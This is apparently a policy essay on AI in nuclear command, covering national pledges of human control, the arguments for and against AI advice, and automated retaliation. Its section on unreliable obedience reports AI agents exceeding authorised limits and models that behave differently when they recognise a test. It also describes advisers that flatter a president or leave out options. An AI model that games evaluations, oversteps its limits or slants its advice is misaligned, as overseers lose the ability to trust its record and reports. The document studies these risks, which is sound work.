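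The bill for fiscal 2027 might go further. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but not for choosing nuclear targets. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. The House passed its bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text at the end of November. Until they finish, section 1638 remains the main American statute on AI and nuclear use.

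The Trump administration has kept the promise of a human in the loop while loosening much of the policy around it. In May 2026 it told the NPT review conference that the United States would retain "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. On 5 June the president signed a new memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, which rescinded and replaced Biden's. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The October 2024 ban rested on Biden's memorandum, so it has probably lapsed unless another order restates it. NSPM-11 also gave the defence secretary 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, so the directive's 2023 wording may not last.

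### The other nuclear states

Russia's published doctrine, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, gives the decision on nuclear use to the president. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia added that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. The quotation comes from the Arms Control Association's unofficial machine translation, so the wording may not be exact. "The field of nuclear weapons" could include warning and planning as well as the decision to launch. But the statement leaves room for machines to have a role too, and even for a system that acts by itself under a leader's oversight. Russia has also opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them, though it has not defined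 "decisive role" itself.

China's only plain statement about AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons is the one Xi made with Biden. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025) calls for ensuring that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons systems stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The sentence is not limited to nuclear weapons. Responsibility also differs from control, because a government can hold a commander responsible for a machine that nobody could have stopped. For its nuclear forces, China stresses highly centralised command and units that follow the Central Military Commission's orders exactly, out of the same fear Truman had, that an officer would act without orders.

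India has made two statements in 2026 that differ in scope. In February its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This was a promise about India's own conduct, and it might cover choices about alert levels or deployment. In October Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India at the United Nations, acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and said that India espouses the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, 2026). That principle applies to every country, but only to the decision to use the weapons.

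Pakistan supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. In its statement to the United Nations, Pakistan described this as a principle that other states had adopted and made no separate pledge about its own arsenal. It has, however, endorsed the broad formula on "informing and executing" in the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI.

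Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons and has published no doctrine for them. North Korea's law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces, but it also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would carry out the strike. An officer seems more likely, which would make the provision a form of pre-delegation.

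Five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, China and India) have said plainly that people should decide on nuclear use. Russia and Pakistan have come close to saying so, and a looser count would include them, making seven.

### What each wording covers

The table shows whether each wording, read literally, rules out three imaginary systems. In the first, software reports a missile attack to the president, and nobody checks the report first. In the second, the president orders an attack and software sends the commands to the missiles with no crew in between. In the third, software gives the launch order itself.

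| Wording | Warning that nobody has checked | Launch with no crew after a leader's order | Launch order from software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over "the decision to use" (Biden and Xi, 2024; India, October 2026) | No | No | Yes |
| "Human political control" (Britain, June 2022) | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" (United States, Britain and France, August 2022) | Yes, if the check is critical | Yes | Yes |
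| "Positive human actions in execution" (section 1638, 2024) | No | Yes, as policy | Yes, by implication |
| "Decisive role" for human judgement (Russia, 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |

Every wording of the promise rules out, or probably rules out, an AI system that gives the launch order. No state is publicly known to want such a system, so this is also the easiest promise to make.

Wording that requires human control over "the decision" doesn't cover what comes before or after it. A president could decide within six minutes, relying on a false alarm from software and a list of options ranked by software, and the decision would still be under human control. The wording also doesn't specify which human decides. Eisenhower's commanders would have met India's test, since they were people. So would the letters that each British prime minister writes by hand in peacetime, telling submarine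 captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, even though the prime minister writes them without knowing anything about the war.

The formula on "informing and executing" covers much more, but it applies only to "critical" actions, and none of the three governments has published a list of these. Confirming a missile warning is surely critical, but sorting satellite images two weeks earlier probably isn't, even if a mislabelled truck in one of them ends up in the president's briefing. A ministry that wants to automate a step therefore has a strong incentive to call it routine.

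The American commitment to human control changed slightly between 2022 and May 2026. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions, while the 2026 report promises one "for informing and executing" them. Without "critical", the administration can no longer justify automating a step by calling it minor. But without "all actions", one officer somewhere between the satellite and the president might be enough, where the older text called for a person at every critical step. Officials may simply have shortened the sentence. The Arms Control Association treats the new wording as a reaffirmation of the same policy, which is the natural reading until the government explains the change.

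It is also unclear what "in the loop" means for a missile warning. The Pentagon's 2012 definition was written for weapons that need a person to select and authorise their targets. A missile-warning officer instead judges whether an attack shown by the sensors and software is real. Nobody has specified how much time, independent data or authority to disagree the officer must have for that judgement to count as human control, so a government could keep its promise with an officer who has thirty seconds and one screen.

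Section 1638 has nearly the opposite gap, because its principle applies only after the president has decided. The phrase "positive human actions in execution" fits the missile crew with its keys, and it protects the crew's role more clearly than any of the other texts does. An opponent in Congress could cite the statute against a proposal to connect the president's order directly to the missiles. But the section does not protect against a president who decides on bad information, and a crew that turns its keys after a valid but mistaken order has complied with it.

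Vaddi described to ChinaTalk a harder case that falls between a human order and an automatic launch. A president approves a general option, such as destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and attack their own targets. The United States has no nuclear weapon of this kind, he said, but planners might see the benefits in thirty years. A human would have decided to use nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi required. But a human would probably not control "all actions critical to executing" that decision, because the weapons would choose each target, and it is hard to see how that choice could not be critical. McGuire would forbid fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, and thinks their military value may be too small to justify them.

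McGuire reads the American commitment more narrowly than it is worded. He calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning and detection, though he says the president must be the one to press the button. This is consistent with the 2022 sentence, which promises to keep people involved in warning without ruling out software. But McGuire insists on a human only for the first decision to use nuclear weapons. Once they are flying, he said, "all bets are off", and AI might be making further decisions on their use. The 2022 sentence, however, applies "in all cases", and covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it. If a former official who pushed for the commitment thinks it may not hold after the first strike, other governments can't be sure how much of it the United States would keep in a war.

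## The case for keeping AI out of nuclear decisions

A government is more likely to keep a promise of human control in wartime if it accepts the reasons behind the promise. Advocates of human control agree that no machine should decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but disagree about whether one should advise the person who decides. Nobody can undo a mistaken launch, but that is a reason for caution about any decision-maker, human or machine. Advocates offer three arguments against machines in particular, about responsibility, the value of hesitation, and whether a powerful model would do what its commanders meant.

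### Banning the decision, or the advice as well

In July 2026 about 200 people met for three days at Castel Gandolfo, the popes' summer retreat near Rome, to discuss AI and nuclear war. They included 30 Nobel laureates and around 20 leading AI researchers, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026), and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). The participants adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), usually called the Rome Declaration. It warns that AI in nuclear command could rush people's judgement in a crisis, or even replace it.

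The declaration is firmest about the launch itself, saying that an automated system should never make the "final decision". For the rest of nuclear command, the participants want a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI, so that humans keep "meaningful human control", but they define neither phrase. A general who wants AI to draft a president's options could sign the declaration as long as he thought his own project was not reckless. Religion Watch reports that Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the Pope's vicar for Rome, insisted that no machine or algorithm belongs at the centre of decisions on humanity's survival, which seems to leave less room for an AI adviser than the declaration does.

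Rob Maness, a retired US Air Force colonel who commanded a bomber squadron and a wing with a nuclear mission, wrote in 2025 in Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US armed forces, that America must reject AI in the president's decision-making process. He feared, among other things, that a system would misread satellite images and recommend a pre-emptive strike, so his objection covers recommendations as well as orders. But he also called for better "intelligence fusion", the combining of reports from many sources, which the Pentagon increasingly uses AI to do. He would apparently accept software that helps to combine intelligence, but not software that advises the president on how to respond.

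He may have softened since. In a September 2026 article for Townhall, a conservative news site, he called decision support "a tool" and decision replacement "a surrender of sovereignty". The article is mainly about governing dangerous AI with methods borrowed from nuclear policy, so he may not have been thinking of a president's nuclear briefing. He still wants a named human to be accountable, and says a model's recommendation doesn't replace a chain of command.

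Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, published the article *Salvific User Error* in the April–May 2026 issue of the journal *Survival*. According to a long summary by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, he thinks AI can help with data analysis, intelligence and the reliability of nuclear systems, but should not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

Banning AI only from making the decision itself may achieve little. An article in War on the Rocks argues that keeping AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) worries that AI will distort the information leaders use and the choices they consider. The scientific advisers of the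 Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, raised the same concern about information (NTI, 2025). None of these three sources concludes that AI must stay out of advice altogether. To support that conclusion, one of the arguments below must apply to AI that only advises.

### Who answers for the killing

The argument from responsibility runs as follows:

1. Whoever decides to kill millions of people must be able to bear responsibility for it.
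2. To bear responsibility, one needs a conscience and an understanding that the victims are people.
3. A machine has neither.
4. Therefore a machine must not make the decision.

Pope Leo XIV makes a version of this argument in *Magnifica Humanitas*, the May 2026 encyclical that inspired the meeting at Castel Gandolfo. In a passage quoted by the USCCB, the conference of US Catholic bishops, he writes that moral judgement cannot be reduced to calculation, so people may not entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. Maness similarly argues that the president must bear the "moral weight" of using nuclear weapons and answer for it to God, the American people and history.

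The Pope's objection doesn't depend on how often machines make mistakes, so it would still apply to a system that ordered half as many mistaken launches as presidents would. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths will find that perverse, since it means accepting a higher risk of nuclear war so that a person can be responsible for it. The dilemma is hypothetical for now, because nobody can show that a machine would order fewer mistaken launches. But it separates people who oppose machine decisions on principle from people who would change their minds if the machines became good enough.

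The best objection is that responsibility can rest with whoever deploys the system. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's bad advice, and the ruling did not depend on the chatbot having a conscience. Similarly, a president who switched on an automatic launch system would be responsible for what it did.

Defenders can reply that the president would be responsible only for approving a policy in peacetime, and that nobody would have judged that these cities should be destroyed on this night, for this reason. That is a real difference, but it also counts against some arrangements that leave the decision to people, such as the British prime minister's letters to submarine captains. A captain who opens one can notice that something is wrong, which may be enough to defend the British practice against this objection. Still, anyone who makes this argument should be uneasy about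 the letters.

Responsibility may also be worth little after a nuclear war, when there might be no court or electorate left to hold anyone to account. Any practical value it has comes beforehand, when a leader hesitates because they expect to carry the guilt. Delegating the decision to an AI could weaken this restraint. *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, suggests that leaders might welcome an AI decision-maker because it would spare them the judgement of history. The article offers no evidence that any leader thinks this way, but the incentive is easy to see.

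The argument from responsibility applies only to full delegation. If a president decides after reading an AI's advice, a person can still answer for the decision. Presidents already rely on satellites and radars whose workings they don't understand, and nobody thinks this excuses them. At most, the argument requires that the president be able to question and reject the advice. General Anthony Cotton accepted something close to this when he led US nuclear forces. Shanahan quotes him telling the Senate in March 2025 that AI would speed up decision-making but remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

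### Leaders who could pause, doubt and talk

A second argument rests on the history of nuclear crises:

1. These crises have ended without nuclear war partly because people took their time, doubted what they were told and talked to the other side.
2. A machine built to decide quickly would do less of all three.
3. Therefore giving it the decision would make nuclear war more likely.

Orlando draws on Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, two founders of American nuclear strategy. According to RTVI, he takes from them the idea that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, all of which involve people. The "user error" in his title is the human habit of departing from procedure, and "salvific" means "saving". He thinks doubt, fear and caution have kept deterrence stable, even though they look like defects in an operator.

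One of his examples is from 5 October 1960, when a new radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack to NORAD, the North American air defence command, with 99.9% certainty. The radar had picked up its own signals bouncing off the Moon rising over Norway. The station corrected the report before NORAD told the president. Another is from 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov held back a satellite warning that turned out to be false.

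Maness also cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which shows all three habits. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October, and several of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. Kennedy announced a naval blockade six days later. The two governments then exchanged messages until the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles. A system that chose the best option available on the first morning might well have chosen the air strike.

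An obvious objection is that people also get into these crises through their own mistakes. Soviet leaders badly misjudged how Washington would react to missiles in Cuba. Rose McDermott, who studies the psychology of deterrence, says in Texas National Security Review's *Psychological Biases in the Era of Nuclear Weapons and AI* (2026) that most people have certain basic biases most of the time, so their errors are systematic. Such errors do not cancel out when several advisers share them. Shanahan, who wants people to keep the launch decision, concedes that humans "will forever remain highly fallible".

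The historical examples are also a biased sample, because if human judgement had failed badly enough even once, there might be no historians to record it. They still support a narrower claim, that warning systems have given false alarms with high confidence and people with time to check have caught the error. This is a reason to keep a person who can refuse to launch, even if that person's judgement is no better on average than the machine's. If the two make different mistakes, requiring both to agree to a launch is safer than relying on either alone.

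Some supporters of AI think it would give leaders more time to decide. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) says AI in early warning might do this because algorithms process information faster than people, but adds that more people have argued the opposite, partly because algorithms make errors. Even if AI saved time, commanders could ask the president for a decision sooner instead of allowing longer to think.

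Orlando doubts that anyone could guarantee compliance with a ban on AI launch decisions, and thinks this uncertainty may discourage attack. An aggressor is less likely to strike if it suspects that the response will be automatic, with no human conscience to restrain it. He calls this a modified version of the "madman theory", the idea that enemies will hold back if they think a leader is irrational enough to do anything. This seems to undercut his own case, since it implies that an automatic response would deter attack better than a human decision.

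The deterrent effect Orlando describes comes from suspicion, so a state could benefit from it without building the machine. But Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is reducing human oversight of its nuclear weapons could be destabilising. An enemy who believes a machine is in charge may fear its errors and strike first in a crisis. Maness says that deterrence depends on "credibility, not speed", and that enemies who cannot see how an AI reasons may miscalculate. Neither side of this dispute has direct evidence, because no state has openly handed nuclear decisions to an AI and seen how its rivals behaved.

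Unlike the argument from responsibility, this one also applies to AI that only gives advice. Kimball describes commanders under pressure who receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that leave out creative solutions. If Kennedy had been given a ranked list within minutes, he would have kept his authority but might have lost the days his advisers used to think of something better. But the argument does not rule out all AI advice. A program that searched for reasons to doubt a warning, or drafted a message to the other side, would help leaders do what Orlando and Maness want.

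This argument also supports changes that have nothing to do with AI. A president with six minutes to decide has some time to doubt but hardly any to discuss the decision, whether people or AI prepare the briefing. The Rome participants therefore ask states to lengthen decision times and move away from launch on warning. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin calls time the most valuable resource in a nuclear crisis.

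### Why a capable model might not do what its commanders meant

The argument from unreliable obedience concerns models that can plan and act for themselves:

1. Commanders cannot spell out everything they want, so a model that acts for them has to fill in the gaps.
2. Tests in peacetime cannot show that it would fill them in as its commanders would during a war.
3. A single wrong guess about nuclear use could be catastrophic.
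4. Therefore commanders should not let such a model control nuclear weapons.

"Protect the country" sounds like a clear order, but it leaves out most of what matters. Suppose a model takes it to mean "keep deaths at home as low as possible". In a crisis, the model estimates a 30% chance that the enemy is about to attack, which would kill 100 million people at home. Striking first would destroy most of the enemy's missiles, and the rest would kill 20 million. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of

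0.3 × 100 million = 30 million deaths at home,

against 20 million for striking first, so the model strikes.

Now suppose foreign lives count too, and a first strike or retaliation would kill 50 million people in the enemy country. Waiting leads to 0.3 × (100 million + 50 million) = 45 million expected deaths. Striking first leads to 20 million + 50 million = 70 million, so the model waits. The numbers are invented, but the model was given the same order both times, and changing an unstated assumption about whose lives count reversed the result. Both calculations also treat the 30% chance as fixed, when a leader might lower it by calling the enemy's government.

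A human leader may refuse to strike because the act is unthinkable. Ramirez, a blogger for the Times of Israel, observes that a system built to optimise a goal rejects an action only if the action lowers its score. If the goal is narrow, such as keeping deterrence credible, the system decides whether to escalate by calculating the effect on that goal. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an essay republished by Reader Supported News, argues that an AI might have a notion of winning that its commanders could not follow, and might not understand what Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev meant when they said that a nuclear war cannot be won.

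This worry applies more to a simple optimising program than to a modern language model. A language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear war and can usually explain what a president means by "protect the country", including what is left unsaid. But a model that understands an instruction may still not act on it. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, for example, resumed staff discounts after promising to end them.

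Testing should reveal such lapses, but it can miss differences in what models are trying to do. A model that tries to do what its commanders intend will behave identically to one that has learned to do whatever testers approve of, as long as testers approve of what the commanders intend. No number of ordinary tests will tell the two apart, yet they might behave differently in a war, when nobody is grading their answers. There are also no training data for fighting nuclear wars, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out.

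Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, for example because an exercise contains invented place names or a crisis that unfolds too neatly. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its record will look better than it should. Under the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure would normally put the failure rate below about 1%. If the model recognised 270 of those trials as tests, only the other 30 show how it behaves when it treats the situation as real, and 30 trials can only put the failure rate below about 10%. The testers may not know which 30 they were. It could be just as dangerous for a model to mistake a real crisis for an exercise, because it might then recommend a launch as if it would do no harm.

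In 2026 AI developers reported that their agents had acted outside authorised limits. Gryazin writes that one such case shows that assurances about how a model will behave are not enough, though it doesn't show that a language model could get into nuclear command systems.

People also disobey, which is why Truman's rules and Kennedy's coded locks exist. The argument for human control even depends on disobedience, since Petrov departed from procedure. In the same article, Maness fears that a machine in Petrov's place would have followed the protocol blindly and that language models act beyond the limits of their programming. The first complaint fits rule-based programs, which follow their instructions even when the instructions are wrong, while the second fits language models, which may depart from theirs for reasons that nobody can trace. Maness admires Petrov for disobeying in the direction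 of restraint. Human officers don't always disobey in that direction, but they fear death and usually have families to lose, and engineers don't yet know how to guarantee an equivalent in a model.

A stronger objection is that much military AI has no aims. A classifier that labels radar tracks as missiles or satellites can be wrong, and an enemy can fool it, but it cannot pursue a goal its commanders never gave it. Fear of disobedience is therefore no reason to keep it out of a warning centre. Its error rate might be a reason, and engineers can measure that rate, at least for common events.

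For language models and agents, though, the argument extends to advice. A model with no access to the codes could still shape a decision by leaving out an option or describing a doubtful report as reliable. A tendency to please the president would be enough to cause this, even without a hostile plan.

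## The case for AI that advises human commanders

Many supporters of military AI accept that only a person should order a nuclear strike. They think AI can help that person see what is happening sooner and more clearly, and that refusing the help would also be dangerous. General Cotton took this position when he led Strategic Command. He told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*.

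Cotton was mainly worried about wasted information. In remarks quoted by TWZ, he said that without AI, terabytes of data would "hit the floor". He wanted AI to help sort intelligence and track his own forces. At the 2025 symposium, Major General Neuman argued that the United States would lose if it did not consider AI. Cotton's successor, Admiral Correll, has told Congress that AI is among the technologies changing the character of war, according to The Washington Times (2026).

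Two civilian analysts have made the case more fully. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, wrote *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026). He wants the Pentagon to use AI, including language models, to forecast how an enemy would react to an American attack. Peter Hays, a former space policy adviser at the Pentagon, wrote *On the Precipice* (2026) for the Federation of American Scientists. He sees possible uses in warning, communications and planning, but sets conditions strict enough that some sceptics could accept them.

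### Whose time AI would save

Supporters often say that AI would save time, but the president may not be the one who gets it. If the president wants to launch the silo missiles before an attack lands, the incoming missile sets the deadline, and the time left for thinking is

flight time − detection − assessment − briefing − launch.

In Blair's worst case, that leaves the president six minutes. Cutting a minute from any other step could give the president another minute, provided commanders don't ask for an earlier answer. Work that people finish weeks before a crisis isn't part of this calculation.

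Merging sensor data, such as checking whether a satellite and a radar have detected the same missile, is the use most likely to give the president more time. According to Hays, the military is already exploring AI that can distinguish real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight. He thinks clearer warning data would leave time for longer conferences with more decision-makers, if engineers design the system well and crews use it properly. Faster assessment could save at most the three minutes that Blair allows for it, giving the president nine minutes instead of six. Dismissing a false alarm would save far more time, because nobody would have to call the president, but that depends on AI making warnings more accurate as well as faster. Hays warns that a faster process might skip the independent sensor that would have confirmed or contradicted the first report.

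Rerouting messages would shorten the last step, sending the order. Neuman expects signals to travel in a hundred directions, some over links that an enemy has compromised, and says a human operator could not tell which path is safe. Software that monitors every link could send an order around the compromised ones. In a surprise attack, this might save part of the couple of minutes that Blair allows for this step. It would matter more after the first warheads had landed, when the order might not arrive without it.

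The same software could help the president reach advisers. Blair's account of missed emergency calls suggests that keeping the defence secretary on the line might improve the decision more than sending the order faster would. But Hays points out that automatic rerouting could also cut out a key decision-maker by accident. Authority would then in effect pass to whoever was still connected.

Intrusion-detection software learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. It doesn't lengthen the president's six minutes, though it might stop an intruder from using them up with false data or a broken link. But each AI component also gives an attacker something new to corrupt, including its training data.

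Predicting when equipment will need maintenance saves technicians time. A radar that they repaired in March is less likely to fail in a crisis in June, but the president still has six minutes to decide how to respond.

Comparing strike options is harder to classify. In a surprise attack, the president picks from plans that officers have already written, so faster drafting gains almost nothing. In a slower crisis, such as a conventional war that might turn nuclear, cutting drafting time from a couple of hours to a couple of minutes, as Cotton describes, could give the president nearly two more hours to think. But the officers who now spend those hours drafting options presumably also argue about them, so some of the time saved would come from cutting their deliberation.

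### Forecasting the enemy's reaction

Peters takes decision support further than the officers cited above. He imagines a model given profiles of individual Chinese leaders, China's assumed objectives, the forces on each side and how much each side has at stake. A planner asks what would happen if the United States destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. In his example, the model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that China does nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Peters made up these figures to show what an answer might look like. Commanders would treat the answer as a "single input" among others.

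The figures add up to a 12% chance of a nuclear reply, and a president might well accept a war plan at 2% and reject it at 12%. Confirming the 12% estimate to within five percentage points would require the outcomes of about 160 crises that the model rated at 12%, but Peters himself calls these contingencies "largely unprecedented". He concludes that if AI can predict an enemy's response better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it, but nobody has a way to find out whether it can.

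Supporters can answer that nobody has checked human forecasts of nuclear war either, and that planners have to make some forecast. A model might at least show what the forecast depends on. If the chance of a nuclear strike on Guam rose from 10% to 30% when a planner changed one assumption about a Chinese leader, the commander would learn that the plan depended on a guess about one man. This is a good reason to run such a model several times with different assumptions, though it does little to justify trusting any single number it gives.

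Peters also argues against letting AI decide by citing a King's College London study in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. But a program that predicts what China's leaders would do has to play their part, which is close to what the models did in the study. If it overestimates how readily those leaders would use nuclear weapons, its prediction could frighten an American president into striking first.

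### Supporters who would draw the line earlier

Hays sorts possible uses by risk. He rates monitoring equipment, scheduling repairs and training crews as low risk. Medium-risk uses include rerouting messages, helping to choose targets, and sorting the information that reaches a command centre. His high-risk category includes AI that launches nuclear weapons without human authorisation, and also crisis advice that leaders treat as authoritative because they are short of time. The risk of an advisory system therefore depends on its users as well as its design, since the same program becomes more dangerous when they stop questioning it.

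Herbert Lin, a physicist by training who studies security and technology at Stanford, thinks most writing on the subject dwells too much on the dangers. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, proposes five principles:

1. People remain the most important part of nuclear command. Lin finds "in the loop" too vague and prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least raise the question of what the person has to do. He also thinks decisions about nuclear use call for wisdom, compassion and mercy, and sees little progress towards computers that have them.
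2. Governments should judge AI together with the forces it serves. A state with missiles in silos may feel that it must launch them on warning, so a false alarm is more dangerous for it than for a state that relies on submarines.
3. States should not count on treaties to limit their rivals' AI, because inspectors would find it very hard to verify what a computer is for.
4. A state can reduce the risks from its own AI by choosing carefully where to use it.
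5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously checks the people who work with nuclear weapons for warning signs such as crime, drug misuse or money trouble, and software could flag cases for a person to review. It could also help guards to recognise authorised staff, for example by the way they walk.

Under the fourth principle, Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. Mistakes do little harm, companies are already doing something similar, people have time to review the output, and there is a clear right answer to check it against. The rest of the system also keeps working if the AI fails, and an independent safeguard can limit the damage. Predicting when equipment will need maintenance meets all six. Ranking responses in a nuclear crisis might meet only one, since the staff could keep working without the software. Lin therefore thinks AI is better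 suited to tasks with a measurable result, such as planning a cruise missile's route, than to recommending what a commander should do.

Lin argues that a use makes more sense the more conditions it meets, but he also says the conditions have no common scale. Counting them could mislead, because a program might fail only the condition about stakes, which in nuclear command can outweigh the other five. The condition about companies deserves the least weight, since success in a shop shows little about fitness for command. Lin accepts that civilian experience doesn't always carry over.

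John Shanahan reached a similar position from the military side. In 2019, when he ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, he said that nobody in the department was a stronger proponent of AI than he was, but that nuclear command and control was the "one area where I pause" (Breaking Defense, *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, 2019). His 2025 article lists the Pentagon's five functions of nuclear command, but it sorts particular uses of AI rather than grading the functions.

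Shanahan expects AI to be highly valuable in warhead design, weapon safety and security, and scientific discovery, with little risk. He describes this as behind-the-scenes work, which people presumably have time to check. He also sees possible benefits in early warning, but thinks the danger of speeding up nuclear decisions or reducing the human role in them probably outweighs the gains. He would keep language models out of intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions, and he doubts that agents can ever be safe there. In his view, the launch decision must stay with people because machines cannot replicate common sense, an understanding of context or moral judgement.

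Peters quotes Shanahan with approval on the dangers of faster decisions, but recommends language models for forecasting escalation, a task very close to the one for which Shanahan distrusts them. They agree that humans should make the decisions, but that leaves open what advice humans should take from AI. Shanahan doesn't oppose all machine advice. He also worries that leaders will dismiss it and go with their gut, which he thinks could be "equally calamitous" in a nuclear crisis.

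### Who decides when software writes the list

Everyone who makes this argument relies on a distinction between supporting a decision and making it. Lin describes a scenario in which that distinction is hard to maintain. A fully automated chain of systems turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to the national leader. There is a human in the loop because the leader can refuse, but the leader has no other information on which to base a refusal.

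Software can shape a decision even when the leader has other information and some time to think. In a hypothetical case, an enemy sinks an American warship with one nuclear weapon, and the president has a few hours to respond. A program scores four responses by the chance that the fighting will stop within 48 hours and shows the president the top three, although the president cares more about preventing another nuclear attack.

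| Response | Chance that fighting stops within 48 hours | Chance that the enemy uses no more nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional strike on the base that fired | 45% | 60% |
| Nuclear strike on one naval base | 40% | 45% |
| Large strike on the enemy's nuclear forces | 30% | 10% |
| Hold fire for a day and call the enemy's leader | 20% | 75% |

The program drops the fourth response because it scores lowest on the 48-hour measure. The president chooses among the other three and picks the conventional strike, which has the best chance of preventing another nuclear attack. The president would have held fire if the program had shown the full list.

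The president decided which strike to order. The people who picked the 48-hour measure and limited the display to three lines had already chosen between striking and waiting, perhaps a year earlier and with no particular war in mind. Nobody in the room considered waiting and rejected it. The software only gave advice and had no authority over any weapon.

A president would probably think of waiting without any help, so an omission that matters is more likely to be a less obvious option, such as asking a third country to carry a message. In either case, if the president would have acted differently after seeing what the software left out, whoever designed the filter had a share in the decision. Information left out of a forecast that an antenna will soon fail would almost never change what a president does, but information left out of a missile warning or a list of options easily could. Supporting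 a decision and making it can therefore stay separate in maintenance, but they overlap more as the software gets closer to the president.

Defenders can fairly reply that human staffs also filter what leaders see. Officers drew up the short list of plans in the president's satchel in advance, leaving out nearly everything else a president might do, yet nobody concludes that those officers have taken over the decision. Software might filter less. Hays hopes it will point out options that people miss. If it does, it could suggest holding fire when a human staff had left that option out. Engineers could also make it show every option it rejected and why, which few officers have time to do in a briefing. Hays wants the display to set out the trade-offs between different courses of action, so that civilian leaders have room to explore diplomacy.

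The reply shows that filtering alone is no reason to reject AI advice, but it is less convincing if every staff uses the same filter. Suppose the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies each prepare advice separately, and each has a 20% chance of overlooking the best response. If their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they rely on the same model, they could all overlook it as often as 20% of the time. The true difference is smaller, because members of real staffs have often read the same books and sat through the same exercises, so their mistakes aren't fully independent. A government could keep some independence by having at least one staff write down its own options before it looks at the software's.

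## The case for automated retaliation

A missile from a submarine near the coast might destroy the capital and kill the president before he or she had given any order. AI advice would be useless then, because crews would have working missiles but nobody entitled to tell them to fire. Strategists call such an attack a decapitating strike. An enemy that thought it could prevent retaliation this way would have less reason to fear it.

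Suppose an attacker would accept up to 10 million expected deaths among its own people to destroy its rival, and that full retaliation would kill 50 million of them. It will hold back as long as it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 20%. If it believes that killing the rival's leaders would cut that chance to 10%, its expected loss falls to 5 million and the attack looks worthwhile. A system that could order retaliation without the leaders might raise the chance back to 90%, and the expected loss to 45 million.

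Automation would also address an old weakness in threats of retaliation. Once the enemy's warheads have landed, firing back saves hardly anyone, and an officer left to decide might refuse to kill millions of people for nothing. People who want to keep AI out of nuclear decisions value that reluctance, but supporters of automation think an enemy could count on it.

They also argue that automated retaliation makes a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who receives a warning and expects to be dead in ten minutes has a strong reason to launch immediately, even if the warning may be false. If retaliation doesn't depend on the leader surviving, the leader can wait to see whether anything explodes. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who investigated the Soviet retaliation system, says in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) that the Soviets built it partly "to deter themselves".

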